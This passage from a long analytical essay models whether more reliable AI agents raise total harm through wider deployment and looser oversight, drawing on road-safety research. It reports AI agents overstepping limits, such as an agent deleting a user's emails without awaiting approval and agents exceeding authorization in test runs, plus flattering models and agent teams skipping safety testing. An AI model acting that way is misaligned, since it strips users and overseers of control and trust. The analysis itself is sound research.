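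Lower risk might also have little effect on developers who mainly worry about their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even when the risk to themselves could reach 90%. If real developers cared as little about risk, making AI safer would hardly speed them up. But the experiment was a simplified game, and OpenAI's pauses suggest that at least one developer responds to evidence of danger.

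### Arguments that safety research raises risk

Safety research can increase danger even if developers don't respond to it by taking more risk, because it may also make systems more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that safety projects can sometimes bring on AI risks sooner for this reason. It recommends that researchers report how their work affects general capabilities alongside their safety results, and suggests that they avoid advancing those capabilities.

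In Trammell's model, this would mean raising the limit on useful capability. Suppose research doubles S from 10 to 20. Survival rises from 41% to 64% if the limit stays at 9, but only to 50% if the same research raises the limit to 14. If the limit doubles to 18, survival stays at 41%, and if it rises any further, the research lowers survival. A modest advance in capability therefore weakens the case for a safety project without reversing it.

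A second argument is that safety research without regulation can put the most dangerous developer in the lead. On this view, cautious developers adopt costly new safety measures and slow down, while reckless ones ignore the measures and pull ahead. Their more capable models then attract more investment and help to build their successors, which widens the gap.

The argument is weaker for measures that don't slow a cautious developer much. It also depends on how rivals react. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that compete for a commercial prize but share the risk of catastrophe. In the model, when one developer slows down, the others also slow down, but by less. Gan notes that different prizes could change this response.

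Safety research lowers risk in the same model even though the race continues. If every developer must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of the usual 5%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. A common limit on the share of computing power spent on capability research reduces the probability to about 4%, because the limit also removes the reward for getting ahead. These probabilities come from a scenario based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison between policies is more informative than any single figure.

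Gan's study of how one developer divides its computing finds a similar benefit, a fall from 75% to 51%, when the extra safety computing comes out of what customers would have used. However, that case assumes every advance in capability still arrives on its original date, which rules out risk compensation. Taking the computing from capability research instead would slow the developer down. Whether safety work speeds up or delays more dangerous systems therefore depends partly on where its resources come from.

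Safety research can also help developers agree on how dangerous their systems are. The commenter who questioned developers' restraint argues that this matters most when everyone is holding back, because the developer that most underestimates the risk may press ahead. Research that corrects that developer's estimate could strengthen restraint where risk compensation would otherwise be strongest. Trammell welcomed the point and recommends evaluations of dangerous capabilities for a similar reason. They can show a developer that a model is riskier than it thought, without making the model safer to deploy.

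## Harm that reliability gains leave untouched or make worse

Total harm can rise even if deployment grows much more slowly than reliability. A safety gain may reduce only some kinds of failure, while extra use adds to every kind. The failures that remain may also do more damage, because people trust a more reliable agent with bigger jobs and watch it less closely.

### Gains that reduce only some failures

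Suppose a company's bookkeeping agent posts 100,000 entries a month and makes two kinds of mistake. It enters 1,000 payments twice. These duplicates soon show up on the bank statement, and each costs $30 to fix. It also puts 100 expenses in the wrong tax category, which nobody notices until an audit, and each costs $700. The duplicates cost $30,000 a month and the tax errors $70,000.

The developer then cuts the rate of duplicates to a tenth but leaves the rate of tax errors unchanged. In response, the company gives the agent 2.5 times as many entries, an elasticity of 0.4. Duplicates fall to about 250 a month and cost $7,500. Tax errors rise to about 250 and cost $176,000. The agent makes fewer than half as many mistakes as before, but total harm rises by 83%.

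Let m now stand for the share of total harm that comes from the failures an improvement reduces, and measure ε against the reliability of that part alone (here, entries per duplicate). A 1% gain takes m% off total harm and the extra use adds ε%, so total harm changes by

(ε − m)%

Harm rises when ε exceeds m. In the example, m is 0.3, so an elasticity of 0.4 is enough to increase harm. The usual threshold of 1 applies only if the improvement reduces every source of harm in the same proportion.

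The threshold also falls as the improvement continues, because the failures it reduces become a smaller part of the total. After the tenfold gain, duplicates cause only 4% of the harm. This table shows total harm as a percentage of its original level:

| Improvement in duplicates | ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 85% | 98% | 112% |
| 10-fold | 73% | 116% | 183% |
| 100-fold | 70% | 177% | 444% |

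With an elasticity of 0.2, halving the duplicates reduces harm slightly, but a tenfold improvement results in more harm than no improvement would. The bottom row probably overstates the danger, because the response to cheaper failures tends to fade once those failures are rare.

An analyst who counted both kinds of mistake together would see reliability improve 5.5-fold and average severity rise fourfold, from $91 to $365 per mistake. The average rose because most of the cheap mistakes disappeared, not because any mistake became more expensive.

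### Failures that people notice

Developers are most likely to fix the failures that users complain about, and users are most likely to increase their use when those failures become rarer. Failures that users don't notice get less attention from developers and do little to discourage use.

Some failures are obvious. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes one from February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It started deleting them without waiting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

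Influence on a person's judgment is much harder to see. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) asked 50 professional analysts to carry out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The study randomly chose which option the agent would favor, and the analysts went with it 86% of the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so an agent with a consistent bias could tilt thousands of analyses without making an error that anyone would report.

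People may even enjoy an AI's failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that users prefer and trust models that flatter them. It also cites a study of real conversations with Claude, in which users gave favorable ratings to conversations where their beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality. A developer that relied on such ratings could increase both use and hidden harm while its records showed a better product.

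### Harm that safety training cannot reach

Some harm involves no failure. For example, a debt-collection agent could follow every rule and still frighten the people it calls. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorize an AI system, separates harm caused by technical failures from harm caused by intended behavior and by misuse. Making an agent more accurate does little to prevent the last two kinds, and may even help people misuse it. The more harm comes from these two sources, the lower m is.

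Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds a similar division into an economic model. Several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots, use one provider's AI model. Accidents cost the firms money, so they and the provider both have reasons to pay for safety training. Customers also suffer some harm that the firms' fines don't cover. In an appendix, Tsoy writes this harm per unit sold as

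a_c + b_c / n^β

Here n is the effective amount of safety-training data, and β determines how quickly more data helps. Training shrinks the second term but leaves the first, a_c, unchanged.

More training makes each sale less harmful to customers. But it also makes accidents cost the firms less, so they sell more, and every extra sale adds a_c of harm. This second effect outweighs the first only if a_c is large. Tsoy points out that taking customers' harm into account therefore doesn't always justify more spending on safety.

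Suppose a travel agency whose chatbot had perfect safety training could provide a booking for $50 less than the most any customer would pay. Avoidable accidents cost the agency $1 per booking and the customer 20 cents. If training makes these accidents 1% rarer at every agency, each agency saves 1 cent per booking and sales rise by 0.02%. The average customer suffers 0.2 cents less harm. If a_c is $5, the extra bookings add 0.1 cents of harm for each existing booking, so total harm falls. If a_c is $20, they add 0.4 cents, so total harm rises.

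The dividing line is an a_c of about $10, which is a lot of harm for one booking. But if the agency bore nearly all the cost of avoidable accidents, leaving customers to bear only 2 cents, the line would drop to about $1. Customers would gain less, while the agency would have the same reason to expand. Tsoy doesn't use elasticities, but restating the model in those terms gives the same rule as for the bookkeeping agent. At the $10 line, ε and m are both about 0.02.

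A similar division applies to liability. If a new law makes the AI provider pay for accidents, the provider has more reason to invest in safety training, but the cost also makes the business less profitable, which reduces investment. The second effect is larger if much of the new cost comes from harm that training can't prevent.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes the AI less useful. If it did, sales would grow less and the indirect effect would be weaker.

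### When the remaining failures do more harm

A hypothetical agent takes 10,000 actions a month and fails in 1% of them. Each failure costs $100 on average, so total harm is $10,000 a month. A new version fails in 0.1% of its actions. Its owner triples its workload, gives it larger jobs and supervises it less, and the average failure now costs $400. The agent now takes 30,000 actions a month and fails 30 times, causing $12,000 of harm. Failures fall by 70%, but total harm rises by 20%. In this example, ε is 0.48 and σ is 0.60, so both are below 1 but their sum is 1.08.

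*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, by Vishal Srivastava and Tanmay Sah, divides severity into the chance that a failure leads to harm and the average loss when it does. In the example, less supervision might double the chance from 20% to 40%, and larger jobs might double the loss from $500 to $1,000. Together, these changes would raise severity from $100 to $400.

Srivastava and Sah expect the chance of harm to rise with automation, which they score from 0 to 1. The score is the highest of three ratings: how far the system makes its own decisions, how hard it is for people to override those decisions, and how slowly people detect failures. They use the highest rating because one weakness can be enough to let a failure through.

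They give an invented example of a lender that handles 1,000 loan applications a month. Its system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. The expected loss is $225,000 a month with human review, when the automation score is 0.1 and 15% of failures do harm. It rises to $1,275,000 a month with almost no review, when the score is 0.9 and 85% of failures do harm. The elasticity of loss with respect to automation averages about 0.8 between these two points.

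A lender might drop human review after a reliability gain, as the translation company dropped its proofreader. With one-tenth as many failures and almost no review, it would expect to lose $127,500 a month. That is 43% less than before the gain, but keeping the review would have cut the expected loss by 90%. If the lender also handled 77% more applications, it would lose slightly more than before the gain.

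### The Knight Capital example

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The system traded automatically for 45 minutes and lost $440 million before staff stopped it. Srivastava and Sah use the case to illustrate their formula, with mostly assumed numbers. They set the chance that a failure leads to harm at 90% and the maximum exposure at $500 million, so the chance of failure must be about 98% to match the actual loss.

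They calculate that the expected loss would have been $74 million if closer oversight had cut the chance of harm to 15%, and $45 million if better testing had instead cut the chance of failure to 10%.

The 98% figure is weak evidence of how likely the error was, because the calculation uses one actual loss as the average over many software releases. A firm that has such an accident once in 1,000 releases would calculate the same figure in the year of the accident. The assumed figures also imply an elasticity of about 1.6, twice the lender's.

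The 45-minute duration is more informative. If the losses built up evenly, a switch that stopped trading after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million. Stopping failures quickly matters for AI agents too, because they can repeat or build on a mistake over many steps before anyone notices. Srivastava and Sah leave open whether highly automated systems also take on higher-stakes work. If they do, automation raises both parts of severity.

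Their formula also assumes that automation doesn't change the failure rate, though they acknowledge that it may have discouraged testing at Knight. Srivastava's *R-BED* builds on the formula but drops this assumption, and defines the failure rate for a whole system, including its tools, permissions and safeguards. A model that behaves well by itself may exceed its authority once it has tools and reads untrusted text, so the reliability gain that a developer measures may shrink when a customer gives the agent more to do. In the example where harm rose by 20%, if the agent's new permissions had made failures twice as common as the tests predicted, the failure rate would have fallen only fivefold and total harm would have risen by 140%.

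### Reversibility and reach

Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the amount outstanding and the share of that amount they can't recover. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt this formula to AI agents. The chance of default becomes the chance of a harmful action, and the amount outstanding becomes the "blast radius", the number of records, accounts or dollars that the action can affect. The share they can recover becomes the chance that someone detects the harm in time, multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it.

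Suppose an agent's mistake can spoil 1,000 customer records, at a cost of $10 each. Staff notice 90% of mistakes in time and can repair 80% of the damage from those, so they recover 72% of the damage overall and the average mistake costs $2,800. The company then gives the agent access to 2,000 records. Staff also check its work less often, so they notice only half of its mistakes in time. With the same repair rate, they now recover 40% of the damage, and the average mistake costs $12,000, more than four times as much, even if the agent behaves no worse than before.

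This version separates two decisions a company makes as it comes to trust an agent: how much access to give it and how closely to watch it. It also shows why irreversible actions need different treatment, since their recovery rate is zero however quickly staff detect them. The company has to prevent these actions or limit what they can affect.

Multiplying the average value of each factor can greatly underestimate harm, because the factors may rise together. An attacker who takes control of an agent can make it misbehave, hide the evidence and widen its access at the same time. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks occurred in only 3% of the simulated episodes but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. Nagaraj and Lee chose the parameters for illustration, so the exact ratios mean little. But if attacks do cause most of the harm,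 training that prevents only ordinary mistakes has a low m, and a small rise in use can cancel its benefit.

### How much oversight users give up

The most detailed evidence on oversight comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes from this evidence that oversight changes form with experience.

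Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn still took about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust Claude Code more even when it had not become more reliable. Anthropic notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may just have changed a setting that never suited them.

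Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. However, users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they save their attention for larger decisions. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also adjusted their oversight to the task, although one often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something".

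How much harm people add by giving up these checks depends on how many failures the checks caught. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. If reviewers miss 86% of dangerous commands, removing the reviewers raises severity by only about 16%.

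Reviewers did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When people reviewed the agent's requests themselves, they approved about 40% of the actions that went beyond its task. Removing reviewers this good would raise severity 2.5-fold. Real users may also be more careful than Anthropic's testers, because the testers weren't working on their own projects.

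We can use these results to roughly estimate how the extra autonomy in Claude Code could affect severity. If the share of sessions without individual approvals rises from 20% to 40%, severity rises by about 3% with reviewers like Anthropic's testers and by 23% with reviewers like those in the other experiment. Both figures leave out the extra interruptions, which should make the rise smaller. Both are far below the fourfold rise in the earlier example.

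Replacing human approval can even lower severity. Anthropic has made an automated check the default for many Claude Code users, and it let through 11% of the commands in the test instead of 86%. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but a strengthened version of the check also missed only 7% of attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. If a reliability gain encourages users to replace careless human review with a good automated check, σ may be negative.

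A larger rise in severity would probably come from giving agents more authority. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. If an irreversible failure does 100 times as much harm as a reversible one, and both kinds of action fail equally often, doubling that share to 1.6% would raise average severity by 44%. Quadrupling it to 3.2% would raise average severity 2.3-fold. Agents also take more authority than they are given. Researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded what users had authorized in 19.2% of test runs, as SmarterArticles reports.

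None of these studies measures σ, because they track users gaining experience, and σ describes what happens when the agent becomes more reliable. A randomized comparison like the one suggested for ε could also measure σ if researchers recorded how much authority and supervision each group chose. Researchers couldn't rely on the official settings for this. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an agent whose requests people approve automatically has more autonomy than the company's policy states. It recommends recording how quickly reviewers approve requests and how often they reject them, and testing whether they catch planted errors.

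## When harm is not proportional to volume

Every condition so far assumes that doubling the number of actions doubles the harm if reliability and severity stay the same. That is reasonable for agents that work alone on separate jobs. But harm may grow more slowly than volume if people get better at handling agents as they encounter more of them, and faster if the agents interfere with each other.

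### The exponent β

Let harm vary with volume to the power β:

H = k × V^β × p × s

Here k is a constant, and p is the failure rate at a fixed volume, such as that of a standard test. (The failure rate in real use already includes the effect of volume, so combining it with β would count that effect twice.) When reliability rises by 1%, p falls by 1%. Volume rises by ε%, which raises V^β by βε%, and severity rises by σ%. Total harm therefore changes by

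(βε + σ − 1)%

and rises if βε + σ exceeds 1. With fixed severity, the threshold for ε is 1/β:

| β | Extra harm when volume doubles | Threshold for ε | Harm after a tenfold reliability gain, if ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 74% | 1.25 | 44% of the original |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 63% |
| 1.5 | 183% | 0.67 | 158% |

Volume grows 6.3-fold throughout the last column. With the same safety gain, harm falls by more than half when β is 0.8 but rises by 58% when β is 1.5.

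### Safety in numbers

Road researchers have long estimated exponents of this kind, because their standard crash models raise traffic volume to a power. Elvik and Bjørnskau (2017), in *Safety-in-numbers*, combined studies of accidents between motor vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists. The exponents were 0.50 for motor vehicles, 0.43 for cyclists and 0.51 for pedestrians. Doubling the number of pedestrians is therefore associated with only about 40% more accidents, which makes each pedestrian's risk about 30% lower, a pattern researchers call safety in numbers.

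Each exponent applies only if the other kind of traffic stays the same. If pedestrians and cars both double, accidents grow by a factor of 2^0.51 × 2^0.50, or about 2. Similarly, β could be well below 1 if only the number of AI agents grows, but might be close to 1 if the number of customers grows too.

Researchers disagree about whether larger numbers cause the lower risk. Jacobsen's *Safety in numbers* (2003) argued that they do, because motorists adjust their behavior when more people are walking and cycling. Comparable mechanisms exist for AI. Staff who deal with agents every day may learn to spot their mistakes, and after one customer reports a flaw, a developer can fix it for all of them.

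The rival explanation is "numbers in safety", the idea that people walk and cycle more where it is already safe. Heydari and Elvik (2022) warn in *Further compelling evidence for safety-in-numbers* that ordinary crash models can't separate the two explanations. In *Safety-in-numbers*, an updated review, Elvik and Goel (2019) put the exponents close to 0.40 but found that they varied widely between studies. Nearly all of those studies compared different places at one time, so Elvik and Goel could not tell whether the effect was causal.

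The same problem would affect a comparison of companies that use AI agents. Suppose one company's agents perform 100,000 actions and fail in 1% of them, while another company's work suits agents better, so its agents perform a million actions and fail in 0.2%. The second company has ten times the volume but twice the failures, 2,000 instead of 1,000, which looks like an exponent of 0.3. Yet harm could be exactly proportional to volume within each company, and the second may use agents more because they fail less.

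Following the same places over time is a better test. *Contextualising Safety in Numbers* (Aldred, Goel and colleagues, 2017) compared changes in the number of people cycling to work with changes in deaths and serious injuries among cyclists in 202 areas of Britain. The exponent was 0.33 for 1991–2001 and 0.79 for 2001–2011. The second estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 1.08, so it is compatible with proportional growth. From 2001 to 2011, cycle commuting across Britain grew by 14%, while deaths and serious injuries grew by 18%. An exponent below 1 doesn't guarantee that risk will fall as volume grows, because other conditions can get worse. The study also could not rule out that falling risk had led more people to cycle.

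Pamuditha and Levinson (2025), in *'Numbers in Safety' for Pedestrians in Melbourne*, measured that reverse effect at 21 intersections. When an intersection's yearly count of serious pedestrian crashes rose by one, about 0.7% fewer people walked there the following year. This response is a deployment elasticity in another setting. The intersections typically had zero to four crashes a year, so one more was a large proportional increase, and ε was at most a few hundredths. A response this weak would explain little of the safety-in-numbers pattern, although people may respond more over longer periods or where they have more choice of route.

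### Interaction among agents

Crashes involving several vehicles increase faster than traffic volume. Høye and Hesjevoll (2020), in *Traffic volume and crashes*, combined 521 crash models from 118 studies and found an exponent of 0.875 relating all crashes to traffic volume. The exponent was 0.55 for single-vehicle crashes and 1.21 for multi-vehicle crashes. Doubling the traffic thus goes with 47% more single-vehicle crashes but 131% more multi-vehicle ones, because vehicles have more opportunities to hit each other.

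Agents that share a codebase, a budget or a calendar can also clash. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 20 agents form 190. If every pair is equally likely to clash, doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of clashes, so β for this kind of harm is close to 2. If each agent deals with only five others, however many agents there are in total, doubling the number of agents only doubles the clashes, and β is 1.

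Most systems would have some harm from agents acting alone and some from clashes between pairs of agents. If the first kind grows in proportion to V and the second to V², then β at any moment is 1 plus the share of harm that clashes cause. At a share of 10%, β is 1.1 and the threshold for ε is 0.91. After volume grows tenfold, clashes cause 53% of the harm, β is 1.53 and the threshold is 0.65. With an elasticity of 0.8, total harm would fall at first and later rise, even though agents and users had not changed their behavior.

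Attackers can also push β above 1. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's models, breaking into a widely used AI model costs an attacker the same however many agents run on it, but the payoff grows with the number of agents. A larger fleet therefore attracts more attacks, and each successful attack does more damage.

### Experiments with teams of agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

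The teams chose less safety than the single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models.

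Agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished sepsis software, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they noticed it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but much less of the gap in the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification. This usually brought the team close to the single agent's level or above it.

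These results do not provide an estimate of β. Every software team had nine agents. Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams of 11 and 12 agents write consulting proposals, but those two teams differed in structure as well as size. Each team, like the single agent, produced one piece of work, so the experiments measured how dividing up a job changes its failure rate, not how harm grows as agents do more jobs. The success of the remedy also suggests that β for teams would depend heavily on how people organize them.

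*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares one agent serving several users with a team in which each user has a separate agent. In its 77 scenarios, users share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. In the harder clinic scenarios, where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol teams gave 57% of urgent patients a timely appointment while rebooking the patients they displaced, compared with 93% for the single agent.

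Budget teams had 4, 8 or 16 agents, and larger ones did worse. But many of their agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, so the average number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. Counting agents would therefore badly overstate the growth in volume. Teams of different sizes also faced different scenarios, and the scores for this task measure the value of completed work, not damage. An exponent fitted to these scores would be weak evidence of how harm grows with volume.

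With better instructions, Opus 5 teams outperformed the single agent. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent.

*Silo-Bench* (2026) covers a wider range of team sizes, with information split among the agents. Teams of two lost 15–49% of a single agent's success rate, and teams of 50 lost 80–100% on the harder tasks. This trend makes a β above 1 more plausible for work that agents can't do separately, although failing to finish a task is not the same as doing damage. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) attributes differences in how errors multiply to whether a system has checks that catch them before they spread. Adding such checks as a fleet grows could keep β closer to 1.

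### Correlated failures

Agents that run on the same model may all fail at once, and it is a common mistake to conclude that this raises expected harm. Here are 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day at a cost of $1,000:

| How they fail | Possible outcomes on a given day | Expected harm | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | Usually between 0 and 3 failures | $1,000 | About $1,000 |
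| All together | 1% chance of 100 failures, otherwise none | $1,000 | About $10,000 |

Correlation makes the outcomes ten times as spread out but leaves the average unchanged, so it doesn't affect β. The spread still matters to a company that could survive losing $3,000 but not $100,000. Adding agents makes independent failures more predictable as a share of the fleet, but it doesn't reduce the share affected by a fault they all have in common. Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this result for extreme losses and recommend limiting dependence on any one model.

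Expected harm rises if simultaneous failures do more damage than separate ones. If the company can repair only ten agents a day at the usual cost of $1,000 each, and each additional failure costs $3,000, then 100 simultaneous failures cost $280,000. If each agent has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, expected harm is $2,800 a day when the agents all fail together and about $1,000 when they fail independently.

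Correlation can also change the result when a job needs agents to make different choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that chose between two resources, A and B. A group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents asked for A and at least two for B. When the agents in each group saw different numbers in their prompts instead of the same one, total requests for A fell only from 160 to 158 out of 216. But the choices within groups became more varied, which let nine of the 24 groups finish every job.

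Failures that spread add new failures to the total, unlike failures with a shared cause. If each failure triggers an average of 0.2 others, and those trigger more at the same rate, the total rises by 25%. At an average of 0.8, the total becomes five times as large. If agents in a larger fleet also have more contact with one another, this average may grow with volume, in which case β will exceed 1.

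*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) found that the sizes of chains of reactions among interacting agents followed a truncated power law with an exponent between 2 and 3. In that range, rare, very large chains account for most of the variation in size, but the average size remains limited. The study measured reasoning and delegation, not accidents.

### When one event is enough

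For a catastrophe that nobody could recover from, the important quantity is the chance that it happens at all. If each of V actions independently has a chance p of causing it, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^V

At one in a million per action, a million actions bring the chance to about 63%, and the result is nearly the same for any small p when V = 1/p. When p is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−Vp), which depends only on V × p, the expected number of catastrophes. The chance therefore rises exactly when V grows by a larger factor than p falls. The threshold for ε is again 1, but the size of the effect depends on how likely a catastrophe already is:

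| Expected number (V × p) | Chance of at least one | Chance if V × p doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 18% |
| 1 | 63% | 86% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.995% |

A tenfold gain in reliability with an ε of 1.3 would double V × p. This nearly doubles the chance of at least one catastrophe if that chance is small, but hardly changes it if it is already close to certainty. Safety gains also have little effect on a chance that high. Halving V × p from 5 to 2.5 lowers the chance only from 99% to 92%, and lowering it to 10% takes a 47-fold reduction in V × p. If the table covers one year, however, the halving still doubles the average wait for a catastrophe, from about 10 weeks to 21.

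The chance also adds up over the years. If ε is exactly 1 and there is no independent growth, a 1% yearly chance stays at 1% and the cumulative chance reaches 63% over a century. If V × p instead starts at 0.01 and falls by 10% every year, the chance over all future years is less than 10%.

Correlation between failures matters more here than it does for expected harm. The 100 agents in the earlier example have a 63% chance of at least one failure on a given day if they fail independently, but only a 1% chance if they all fail together. If a single failure would be catastrophic, agents that fail together are far safer, even though the expected number of failures is the same.

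A hidden flaw can have a similar effect. Imagine a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that causes a catastrophe once in 1,000 actions, and no risk if it doesn't. The average risk per action is one in 10,000, so the formula would give a 63% chance of catastrophe after 10,000 actions, but the true chance is about 10%. Halving the number of actions would barely reduce that chance, while finding and removing the flaw before release would eliminate the risk.

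## How large the response is

Whether safer AI does more harm in total depends largely on the deployment elasticity, ε. No published study appears to have estimated ε for any AI system, and the values used so far have been assumptions. The closest evidence is research on how drivers respond to safer cars and how AI customers respond to prices.

Someone with a safer car can drive further or less carefully. Driving further raises volume, which is the response ε describes. Driving less carefully raises the harm per mile. The AI equivalent is giving an agent riskier work or less supervision, which is counted in σ. Nearly all the research on safer cars is about less careful driving.

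### Safety rules and seat belts

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. The economist Sam Peltzman studied how road deaths changed afterwards, allowing for economic and other conditions. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his most confident conclusion, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He found that deaths among car occupants fell but deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists rose, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman tentatively suggested that drivers who felt safer drove more aggressively.

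That would be a rebound of about 100%. All of it came from riskier driving, because Peltzman measured deaths per mile. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) was more cautious about behavior than his headline result suggests, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that other researchers had found that the same standards substantially reduced occupant deaths. Peltzman's result is fragile because it relies on trends in published death statistics. Anything else that killed more pedestrians or motorcyclists in those years could look like a response to safer cars.

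Seat-belt laws allowed a better test, because American states adopted them at different times after New York's law of December 1984. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, followed the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. People buckle up more where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison between states links higher belt use with more deaths. Cohen and Einav therefore looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had caused, and found that a 1% rise in use cut occupant deaths by about 0.13%.

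Cohen and Einav tested for careless driving by looking at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A driver's seat belt can't protect these people, so more of them should have died if belted drivers took more risks. They found no significant increase, but only about 5,000 such deaths occurred each year, so a small increase would have been hard to detect.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019 and mostly found the same thing. The exceptions included some estimates that gave more weight to populous states, in which deaths outside the car rose after states first allowed police to stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. Both studies used deaths per mile, so neither could show whether belts led people to drive more.

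The government estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, but Cohen and Einav put the figure at 1,500 to 3,000. If careless driving explained the whole shortfall, rebound would be between 46% and 73%, but the evidence on pedestrians gives little support for that explanation. As with home insulation, the shortfall alone doesn't measure rebound, because the government's estimate may have been too high or the last people to buckle up may have differed from the rest.

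In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) criticize studies that use crash tests or police reports. Researchers using these methods credit seat belts with cutting deaths by 40% to 60%, compared with about 10% in state-level studies. Maheshri and Winston blame the gap on ignoring drivers' behavior and on police data that leave out everyone who didn't crash.

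The gap is smaller than it looks, because the state-level figures mostly describe laws that persuaded only some drivers to start wearing belts. Cohen and Einav also estimated that each percentage point increase in belt use saves 136 lives. At that rate, going from no use to full use would prevent about 39% of occupant deaths. The warning about crash data still applies to AI, because a database of AI incidents contains only failures. It can't show how many actions went well or whether people began taking more chances.

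### Stock-car racing

Racing gives cleaner data than ordinary roads. In NASCAR, the American stock-car series, similar cars race on the same tracks with mandatory safety equipment, mostly in dry weather. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) used these conditions to study individual drivers. Sobel said they could essentially test how the same drivers respond on the same tracks (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, Insurance Journal, 2007).

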